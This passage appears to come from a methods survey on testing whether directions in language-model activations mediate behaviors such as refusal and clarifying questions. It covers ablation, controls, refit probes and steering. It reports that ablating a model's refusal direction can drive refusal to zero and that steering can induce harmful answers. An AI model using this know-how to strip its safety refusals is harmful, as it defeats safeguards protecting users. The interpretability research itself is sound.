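The proposed remedy relies on the fact that many confounds also vary within each group. For instance, both harmful and harmless prompts can be long or short. The researcher found the direction along which prompts in the same group varied most, projected it out, and recomputed the difference of means. In the example, this would delete the second entry and leave (1, 0), the direction that matters. Ablating the corrected direction in Gemma-2 lowered refusal by 17 points, whereas ablating the original had raised it by 3.

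A low cosine between the original and corrected directions suggests heavy confounding. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral and 0.54 in Gemma-2. For refusal in Llama-3 it was at least 0.92, and the correction made the direction slightly worse. This can happen when the largest variation within a group, such as how harmful the requests are, is partly the signal. For sycophancy in Llama-3 the cosine was 1.00 and the correction changed nothing.

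The researcher turned this into a rule that uses the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. The researcher then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it only if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behavior lies entirely on the correct side of zero. Over 22 cases, the rule found all 17 directions that could suppress the behavior and flagged the other five cases.

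That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researcher set the threshold after seeing the same 22 cases. No cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that gap would have given the same result, and nobody knows whether the rule would be right for a cosine of 0.7. The researcher doubts that the threshold carries over to other behaviors. The researcher also takes an alarm to mean that no direction at that layer can suppress the behavior, but the rule tests at most two directions, and ablation can fail for other reasons, such as later layers rebuilding what it removed.

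Correcting for scatter doesn't always help. In the tool-use study, Chen and colleagues rescaled each entry of the difference of means according to its variance. Steering with the rescaled direction left 0.405 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.235 for the original, so the correction weakened the suppression. This was a different correction and a different test, but the result suggests that researchers should compare both versions on development data instead of correcting by default.

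It is better to avoid confounds when writing the prompts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a set of multilingual safety prompts, pairs each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version. Human reviewers checked that the two versions had the same sentence structure and length.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Some confounds are hard to remove because they are closely tied to the disposition. In the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, harmfulness and refusal almost always occurred together, so the direction they found could encode either one or a mixture of both.

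Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model refused.

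The grouping at the final token could still reflect harmfulness, because a model might accept a harmful request after misjudging it as harmless. So Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token and a refusal direction at the prompt's last token, and compared their effects. The two directions were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

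To separate them, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction such as making a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", as if the model now represented the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a dangerous request, the model answers "Certainly", but Zhao and colleagues show an example in which adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". Taken literally, that answer means the dangerous request is harmless, which makes little sense if the direction represents harm but is easy to explain if it promotes negative replies.

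The choice of token may be a weakness. Bajwa and Poesio, citing earlier work on truthfulness, note that activations at a final word can mostly reflect the word itself. If harmful instructions tend to end in different words from harmless ones, a direction computed at the final word will partly encode that difference. The inverted question makes this less worrying, since a direction for sentence endings would be unlikely to change a model's answer about harm.

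A reader of the forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a different objection. The reader argued that a model that refuses declines to answer, so answering "No" isn't refusing, and a direction that produces "No" here may not mediate refusal. One of the paper's authors replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal in the given context. The author expected mixed results if the model weren't instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No", with the model sometimes declining to answer.

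Arditi and colleagues' selection method may favor such a shallow direction. For speed, they scored candidates by the probability that the answer would begin with a typical refusal token, which for Llama-3 was "I". The layer limit was a partial safeguard, and they graded complete answers in the final tests, so the direction they found does more than change the first word. Still, it is safest to use the name "refusal direction" to describe what happens when someone edits the direction. *Question, Then Affirm* and *Minionese* come closer to isolating refusal by grouping prompts according to whether the model refused them, though harmful prompts will still be more common in the refused group unless the experimenter balances harmfulness across the groups.

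The separation also matters for the mediation claim, because the harmfulness direction passes the addition test for refusal. A researcher who had found only that direction could have published it as the refusal direction. A precise paper would describe its direction by the two sets of prompts, the layer and the token. For Llama-3 8B, that would be "the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at layer 12, five tokens from the end". This description is clumsy, but it doesn't assume what the direction represents.

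## Removing the direction: does the disposition need it?

In the removal test, a researcher fixes a direction, runs the model with that direction ablated, and counts how often the behavior still occurs. Interpreting the count requires knowing where the edit applies, what value replaces the coordinate, and how much damage a comparable but meaningless edit would do. Even a large, clean drop can mislead, because the information the direction carried may still be present elsewhere in the activation.

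### Where to make the edit

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edited a single layer at every token. Later layers receive only the edited activations, so nothing can bypass the edit, but those layers can recompute the coordinate from what remains. Arditi and colleagues prevented this by ablating the direction at every layer, which also erases anything else that any layer writes along it.

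The way a direction is ablated can reverse the result. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated a refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3 7B, and refusal of 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model switched from complying to refusing on 33 requests and from refusing to complying on 17, while ablating any of five random directions switched none. The direction clearly affects the decision, but a researcher who looked only for a drop in refusal would have recorded a failure. In a separate test with a lower baseline, an edit to the model's weights, rather than at one layer, reduced refusal from 25% to zero.

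The effect of ablating a direction at a single layer also depends on the layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests a direction that separates Chinese from English in a small Qwen model. About 89% of the characters in the unedited output were Chinese. Ablating the direction in early or middle layers barely changed that share, but ablating it at layer 24 cut it to 17.6%. The paper does not call the direction strictly necessary for choosing a language, because the model may default to English when the signal is missing.

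Removing the direction at every token, including those the model generates, is safest because later layers then have no unedited value to copy.

Software can also introduce an error, as Jiang (2026) describes in *Refit the Probe*. For some models, a standard library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalization step, but an edit to that layer acts before the step. A researcher who finds a direction in the normalized activations and removes it from the unnormalized ones is working with two different quantities, and nothing in the output shows the mismatch.

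### What to put in the coordinate's place

Directional ablation sets the coordinate to zero, but zero has no special meaning in activation space. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations can lie far from the origin, and that the usual level of a behavior in a network is seldom "none". They therefore replace the coordinate with *c*₀, its average on prompts that don't trigger the behavior:

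*h′* = *h* − (*h·r*)*r* + *c*₀*r*

In the earlier tool-use example, *c*₀ is 1.2, and the corrected edit turns the activation (5, 5) into (1.52, 0.36). Plain ablation gave (0.8, −0.6), which isn't very different. If all the coordinates were 50 higher, the direct-answer prompts would average 51.2 and the tool prompts 56.2. The corrected edit would still move a typical tool activation by 5, but plain ablation would move it by 56.2, more than eleven times the gap between the two groups, to a point that the model's activations never reach.

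Something like this probably happened in one of the models Marshall and colleagues tested, a recurrent network from the RWKV family. It answered a harmful request with a string of unrelated characters when they set the coordinate to zero, but with fluent text when they set it to its average on harmless prompts. A scorer that looks for stock refusal phrases would count both answers as non-refusals, so the string of characters could be mistaken for evidence that refusal needs the direction.

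If refusal depended only on this coordinate, setting it to its harmless average should make a model treat harmful and harmless prompts alike. In the same study, however, Llama-3 8B's refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt came close to matching only when the coordinate went past the averages by about half the gap between them. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be imperfect or that the edit may not erase everything. Either way, something besides this coordinate was still influencing refusal at ordinary values.

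Researchers who ablate whole components, such as attention heads, have the same problem and more experience with it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its average, or with its value on another prompt, deletes only what varies across the chosen prompts. This is useful for studying a disposition because, if the harmful and harmless prompts are all English chat messages, the edit keeps the part of the coordinate's value that comes from those shared features.

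Averages can be abnormal too. If harmless prompts have a coordinate of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, their average of 5 never occurs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favors values taken from individual prompts for a similar reason, since every such value occurs naturally. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, setting features to zero did less damage than setting them to their average. When it isn't obvious which value is normal, it makes sense to run the test with more than one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did with zero and the average.

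### What random controls exclude

Removing a direction or subspace might eliminate a behavior because any edit of that size would disrupt the model. A matched random control checks for this by repeating the edit with a random direction or subspace. Different kinds of matching rule out different explanations.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any edit of this form would change the behavior |
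| Random subspace of equal rank | Removing this many directions would change it |
| Random direction of equal variance | Removing this much variation would change it |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels are |
| Direction for another concept | Removing any meaningful direction would change it |

Matching by length, or norm, is the most common kind of matching and the weakest. It makes sense for activation addition, where the vector's length sets the size of the change to the activations. Even there, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a random vector of the same length disrupts the model less downstream. It therefore scales its random vectors until they change the model's output as much as the real intervention does. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) includes a similar control, matched on how much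 it disrupts unrelated prompts, and the steering vectors still far outperform it.

In ablation, giving a random control direction the same length as the candidate direction does not match the size of the edit. Every direction has length 1 by definition, and the size of the edit is the magnitude of the activation's coordinate along it. For an activation of length *L* with *d* entries, the coordinate along a random direction typically has magnitude about *L*/√*d*, which is a small fraction of *L* when *d* is in the thousands. Ablating the control therefore removes very little of the activation, so we should expect little change in behavior.

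Matching random directions to the probe's direction on variance makes the comparison fairer. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. Removing any one of these lowered the models' performance by at most 0.4% on average, so where removing the probe's direction hurt performance substantially, the amount of variation removed wasn't the reason. Jiang also used variance to screen the directions under test. In one pretrained model, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating the probe's direction in that model changed almost nothing, but this isn't evidence either way about whether the model uses that direction.

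The number of random directions also matters. A comparison with *N* random directions cannot give a *p*-value below 1/(*N* + 1), even if the tested direction beats them all. This minimum is about 0.002 for the 500 random directions in one of Jiang's tests, but 0.5 for a single random direction.

Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them don't correspond to any concept the model represents. In the one-layer test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also ablated directions for other concepts. Ablating a direction for the model's persona switched the outcome of 1 request in 100. Ablating a direction for moral judgment switched 12, all from complying to refusing. Ablating the refusal direction had the largest effect, switching 50, but it was not the only direction with a specific effect on refusal.

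### A worked example

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran a removal test on the disposition to respond to requests with a clarifying question. The prompts were 100 everyday tasks, such as comforting a friend whose father had just died. Llama-3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of them and answered nearly all the rest. A panel of six language models, including Llama itself, classified the responses.

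Jalal-Kamali split the prompts into two halves. The difference of means between the two kinds of prompt, taken at layer 40 and the last prompt token, gave a direction from one half. The model then ran on the other half with that direction ablated at all 80 layers. Swapping the halves and repeating the experiment meant that every prompt served once for testing. These are the numbers of clarifying responses:

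| | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Over both halves, the rate of clarifying responses fell from 44% to 14%. Jalal-Kamali also tracked individual prompts. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped producing a clarifying response and two started, so only seven of the nine that produced one after the edit had also done so before. In the second half, 18 stopped and none started. In total, the behavior disappeared on 32 of the 44 prompts that had originally triggered it and persisted on the other 12.

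A claim of necessity in Joshi and colleagues' strict sense requires this prompt-by-prompt record. The record indicates that the direction was necessary on about three quarters of the prompts that triggered the behavior. On the rest, the model may have another way to produce the behavior, or later layers may have compensated for the edit.

The design has other strengths. No direction was tested on a prompt used to find it, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers, so it affected the model, though not this behavior.

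The control is still the weakest part, because it used only one random direction per half, matched only in length. Activations in this model have 8,192 entries and a median length of 12.1 at layer 40, so removing a random direction would typically remove a component of about 12.1/√8192 ≈ 0.13, or roughly 1% of the activation's length. The fitted direction probably removed much more. A set of directions matched on variance would have been a much better control, and setting the coordinate to its average on prompts that the model answers directly would have addressed the concern about setting it to zero.

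It is also unclear what the direction represents. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had produced none of these answers, could predict with 72% balanced accuracy which prompts would lead the 70B model to ask for clarification. Chance is 50%, and the best probe on the 70B model itself reached 87%. Some of the prompts are more ambiguous than others, and the direction may partly track that. It could still be a mediator, since ambiguity in the prompt could well cause clarifying questions through it.

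### The refit objection

Jiang argues that ablating a single direction can't test necessity. Researchers usually conclude that a model needed what the direction encoded if it loses the behavior after ablation, and that it didn't if the behavior remains. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information. Jiang tests that assumption with a *refit check*, training a fresh probe on the ablated activations to see whether the information is still there.

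In Jiang's experiments, a new probe could usually still recover the information after the original probe's direction was ablated. Jiang trained 60 small networks, four for each combination of five architectures and three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even (Parity), tracking the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects (S₃), and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After ablation, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

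A two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network stores a value *y*, either 0 or 1, twice, so that its activation is *h* = (*y*, *y*). A probe learns to read *y* from the first entry, which makes its direction *r* = (1, 0). Ablating that direction gives

*h′* = (0, *y*)

The original probe is now useless, because it gets 0 whatever *y* is. But a new probe can recover *y* perfectly from the second entry.

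The effect on the network's behavior depends on which entry its later layers use. If they use the first, performance collapses even though *y* is still available. Performance doesn't change if they use the second, even though the network depends on *y* completely. So neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs *y*.

The example works because the probe used only the first entry. The difference of means would have given the direction (1, 1), because the average activation is (1, 1) when *y* = 1 and (0, 0) when *y* = 0. Ablating that direction turns both activations into (0, 0), so a new probe could not recover *y*.

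*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation, so when those averages are equal, the probe's average output is the same for each group. Ablating the difference of means makes the two averages equal. The refit objection is therefore much weaker against studies that ablate the difference of means, as most work on refusal does, than against studies that ablate a probe's direction.

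The guarantee, though, covers only the layer, token and prompts that supplied the averages. Jalal-Kamali ablated a direction from layer 40 at all 80 layers, and the difference of means may point in a different direction at other layers. Even at layer 40, the two halves gave directions with a cosine of 0.82, so removing one leaves √(1 − 0.82²) = 57% of the length of the other half's difference. Some of that remainder must be noise from averaging so few prompts, but a new probe could well find something in it. Jalal-Kamali did not run a refit check.

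The theorem also covers only linear probes. If a coordinate is always 0 for one group and equally often −1 and +1 for the other, the groups have equal averages, but the coordinate's absolute value still tells them apart. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can stay informative when judged by how well it ranks examples, which is how many papers report probe accuracy.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

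If removing one direction isn't enough, a researcher can remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, which involves training a probe, removing its direction, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe does better than chance. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to remove gender from word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

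Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the method into a test of what a model uses. They erased a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it could still predict words. Erasing phrase boundaries barely changed accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, even though a probe could detect where phrases start 85% of the time. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

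The method's weakness is that it removes a great deal. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and compared nullspace projection with mean projection, which removes one difference-of-means direction for each category. This table gives BERT's accuracy after each edit, compared with 94.1% before it:

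| Property erased | Nullspace projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For grammatical role, nullspace projection needed 779 projections and mean projection needed 41. Both left a fresh probe close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. But 779 random projections did even more damage than the targeted ones, so the drop to 8.7% after nullspace projection is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The drop to 79.5% after mean projection is evidence that it does, though it suggests a far smaller dependence than the 8.7% figure would.

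Jiang applied nullspace projection to the small networks. On Parity and S₃, ablating a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks therefore relied heavily on representations that had looked irrelevant when only one direction was ablated. The comparison was less clear on the bracket task, because the method removed 100 of the 128 directions, and removing 100 random ones was also very damaging.

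These results make a strong case against concluding from a small drop that a model doesn't use a piece of information. However, an appendix reports single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the architectures on Parity, which is hard to reconcile with a maximum of 4.9%. Also, in seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance. In one run of the tenth combination, the Mamba architecture on Parity, removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained probe to chance but didn't lower the network's performance.

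The tasks are also very different from dispositions. Each has one correct answer at every step, and the networks had to learn to track a single well-defined quantity to find it. No one has identified such a quantity for refusing or asking for clarification, so it isn't obvious which labels a refit probe should predict. For refusal, the labels could record whether the request is harmful or whether the unedited model refuses it, and those can give different results. The networks were also small. Jiang found similar effects on Parity in two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, but these are hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.3 70B.

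### Needing the coordinate and needing the information

Suppose a room has two thermometers and the heating is wired to one of them. If someone unplugs that one, the heating stops working properly, although anyone can still read the temperature off the other. With the current wiring, the heating needs the first thermometer, but an electrician could wire it to the second instead.

A removal test with good controls can support the claim that the behavior needs this coordinate in the model as it is currently wired. Claiming that the behavior needs this information is different, because it means the behavior would fail if the information were not available in any form. That claim requires at least a refit check.

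A mediation claim requires only that the behavior depend on the direction, not that the direction hold the only copy of the information. In the example *h* = (*y*, *y*), if later layers use only the first entry, the whole effect of *y* on behavior passes through that entry. Setting it to its value on a contrasting prompt would switch the behavior completely, so the mediated share is 100% despite the unused copy in the second entry. Jiang is right that ablating one direction doesn't test whether a model needs some information, but it can still test whether the direction is a mediator.

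In one of Jiang's results, for LSTMs on Parity, a newly trained probe was still 86% accurate when nullspace projection reached its limit, but the networks had lost 97% of their performance above chance. Most of the information was still readable, but the networks couldn't use it in the form that remained.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo-3's refusal direction, refusal fell to zero, but a newly trained probe could still read moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy, and the model's moral judgments hardly changed. The probe read moral content rather than the refusal decision, so this isn't a true refit check, but it does show that refusal can depend on something much narrower than the model's knowledge of right and wrong. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction reduced refusal only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on moral judgments fell from 75% to 60%, which random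 ablations didn't reproduce.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar dissociation without ablation. In models that refused less after further training on harmless data, probes at the end of the request still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. At the end of the prompt template, the original probe kept 38% of its separation and a refitted one kept 67%, so part of the apparent loss was a change in how the model stored the information.

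The refit check is most useful when combined with the behavioral result. Assuming that the random controls show no effect, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Fresh probe fails | Fresh probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior drops** | The behavior needs something that the edit removed, possibly the information itself | The behavior needs this coordinate, but may not need the information |
| **Behavior persists** | The behavior doesn't need this information in linear form at this point in the model | The behavior doesn't need this coordinate, but may use another copy |

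"Fails" should mean that the fresh probe does no better than chance at every layer the edit covers, and preferably that a nonlinear probe fails too. Jalal-Kamali's result belongs in the top row, but we can't tell which column without a refit check. This result is enough to support the claim that asking for clarification usually needs this direction in Llama-3.3 70B, but not that the model must represent ambiguity, or anything else in particular, to ask.

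## Adding the direction: is it enough to produce the disposition?

An addition test starts from prompts on which the behavior is normally absent. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it runs and counts how often the behavior appears. For refusal, suitable prompts are everyday requests that the unedited model almost always answers. If the model already refused 40% of them, a nonspecific disturbance might make it refuse many of the others.

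A careful test that adds a direction to a model's activations can show that the direction is able to produce a behavior. But the added direction may do so through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own, so the test can't show that the model ordinarily produces the behavior that way.

### How hard to push

The natural unit for a dose is the gap between the two average activations that define the direction. In the earlier tool-use example, the gap has length 5, so α = 5 is a dose of one gap and α = 500 is a dose of 100 gaps. *Genesis Steering* (2026) uses this unit for a set of refusal vectors in two 8-billion-parameter models. Depending on the vector, the median prompt switched between refusal and compliance at a dose of about 0.7 to 2.5 gaps. These doses are small compared with those of Shih and colleagues, whose vectors were dozens of times too long by this standard.

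The same unit is misleading for comparing vectors. An absolute step of 5 is one gap for a vector of length 5 but two gaps for a vector of length 2.5. In one of the models, the vectors' lengths ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, while the absolute step needed to switch a response varied little. The longer vectors therefore looked more efficient because of their length rather than their direction. It makes sense to use gaps to judge whether a dose is natural, and absolute steps to compare vectors.

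The direction should be added at several doses, because the shape of the dose-response curve is informative. If the coordinate normally drives the behavior, the behavior should become more common as the dose increases within the coordinate's natural range. A curve that stays flat until ten gaps suggests that the added direction produces the behavior in some other way. The curve should also include a dose of zero. In the steering setup of Jalal-Kamali, the model always picks its most probable next token, so the dose alone explains any difference between steered outputs. The zero-dose run is still useful there because it can reveal drift between the weights under test and the hosted model that gave the original answers.

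Strong steering eventually makes a model's output incoherent, which can distort measurements of the disposition. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector derived from training on insecure code could cause harmful answers on unrelated topics. They counted an answer only if it was harmful and scored above 50 for coherence. The count rose with steering strength, then fell as the output degenerated. Because incoherent text can't be counted, the fall doesn't show that the vector stopped promoting harmful answers. Tests for refusal can have the opposite problem, since a model that endlessly repeats "I cannot" would pass a test that looks for stock phrases. For both behaviors, researchers should set a coherence threshold in advance and report the share of coherent answers at every steering strength.

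Other measurements can give an earlier warning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tracks how far steering moves the activations, along with the length and predictability of the output. Uniform steering toward honesty or compassion moved the activations steadily further as the dose rose, and at higher doses the text became less predictable, consistent with the loss of coherence a judge reported.

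### Controls, and when a failure counts

The basic control is to add a random vector of the same length as the direction being tested. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) rescale a random vector to the average length of the real vectors and draw a new one for each prompt, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one unusual draw.

Random vectors, though, lack the context that vectors computed from real prompts carry. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, copied the activation of a single attention head from a prompt about adding clock times into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target. The edit had moved general context,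 not an instruction to add. For a disposition, a comparable control would be a vector computed from two sets of harmless prompts that differ only in topic or style.

A failed addition test needs scrutiny too. Quirke also tried to steer arithmetic in prompts of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. For (7 + 2) × 3 the correct answer is 27, and a successful push toward subtraction would produce 15. Before counting a failure as evidence, Quirke required that

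- the unsteered model answer enough of the problems correctly;
- a sanity check that substitutes the prompt itself succeed;
- some dose preserve the answer when it points toward the operation already requested;
- the same dose measurably change the output.

These conditions held in a Qwen model, and adding the direction did not produce the other operation's answers, even though the operation was easy to read from the activations. The test was invalid in a Llama model, so it provided no evidence either way.

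The same kind of addition did work when the prompt was underspecified. Quirke averaged a direction from worked examples, added it to such a prompt, and recovered known task effects. Filling in a missing instruction appears to be easier than overriding an existing one. A request for three health benefits of yoga clearly calls for an answer, so making a model refuse it is a stricter test than making it refuse an ambiguous request.

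Steering can also fail because the direction poorly represents the examples used to compute it. Suppose the activations for two pairs of prompts differ by (2, 0) and (0, 2). The average difference, (1, 1), points 45 degrees away from both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the individual differences point the same way as the average, and when the two groups of activations are well separated along that direction. It attributes most of the unreliability to variation in the direction of the differences rather than their size. A researcher can check both alignment and separation before running the steering test.

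### How a direction can imitate a mediator

Even a push of natural size can produce the right output by the wrong route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values and then into an output *y*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*),  *y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

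The network copies its input to its output. The first hidden value is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input's value to the output.

Their test is patching, which sets the coordinate along a direction to its value on another input. This amounts to activation addition with a separate strength for each input. Suppose the network receives *x* = 1 and the patch comes from *x* = 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) before the patch and (5, 0, 5) on the other input.

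| Direction patched | Hidden values after | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First value only, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value only, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value only, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2. The whole rise comes from the disconnected value, but the patch spreads it over both values, raising the dormant one to 2. The output becomes 5, as if the input had been 5, while the value that carries the signal is still 1. Keeping the dose within the coordinate's natural range doesn't prevent this, because 5/√2 is a normal coordinate and only the 2 in second place is abnormal.

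Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first by optimizing for a change in the model's answer. In the hidden activations of one MLP layer (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that space are disconnected from the output, because the layer compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs. When they patched only the part of the direction that affects the output, the reduction was 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation slightly increased the preference for the right name.

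In the residual stream, by contrast, patching along the best direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. Patching only the part that the relevant later heads can read still reduced it by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend testing in the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly object that the good direction in the small network also fails the diagnostic, which keeps only the part of a direction that can affect the output. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead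 of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction loses only 60% of its effect, so the diagnostic ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues don't rescale the remaining part to length 1, though they note that the original code does. They expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss for both directions. With or without rescaling, the diagnostic doesn't identify which direction is misleading here. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has hundreds of outputs instead of one.

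Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The direction that reduced the model's preference by 46.7% changed its answer only 4.2% of the time. A change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction in preference of about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

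The disagreement is partly about what counts as a real part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three hidden values would swap the roles of the good and misleading directions, so calling one good and the other misleading depends on treating the original values as the meaningful units. Wu and colleagues think the network copies its input in two equally legitimate ways.

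The objection that matters for mediation still holds. Patching the whole MLP layer did not shift the answer as intended, so changing the prompt doesn't ordinarily change the answer through that layer, at least on balance. Yet patching a single direction within the layer appeared to shift the answer as intended. The layer could contain two real pathways that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which makes that explanation hard to believe. Both teams also agree that the strong result is in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues got the expected answer 70% of the time by patching one direction, compared with about 4% in the MLP layer.

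This problem affects most studies of refusal less because they use the difference of means in the residual stream. A dormant direction has the same value on both kinds of prompt, so it cancels when the means are subtracted. In the small network, the difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), which has no component along the dormant direction.

### Activations the model never produces

Adding the difference of means can still activate a normally inactive part of the network when the later layers are nonlinear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which activations of four numbers feed three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the input is classified as A if the outputs sum to more than zero. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5),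 and the experiment adds this difference once to each activation from class B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

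Both steered activations now count as class A, so a researcher who saw only the totals would record two successes. The second activation counts as class A because of unit 1, which real class A activations also use. The first does so only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. Unit 3 adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two, and it fires because steering has made the fourth entry negative.

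A newly active unit can also have effects that show up only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues connected unit 3 to a third possible answer, a context signal above 0.75 was enough to produce that answer during steering. Without steering, the signal would have had to reach at least 1.

It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, including one based on mean differences, and each moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't make the earlier results wrong. The shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and whether it matters also depends on the claim. An unnatural route would weaken the claim that refusal ordinarily works this way, but not the claim that steering can cause refusal.

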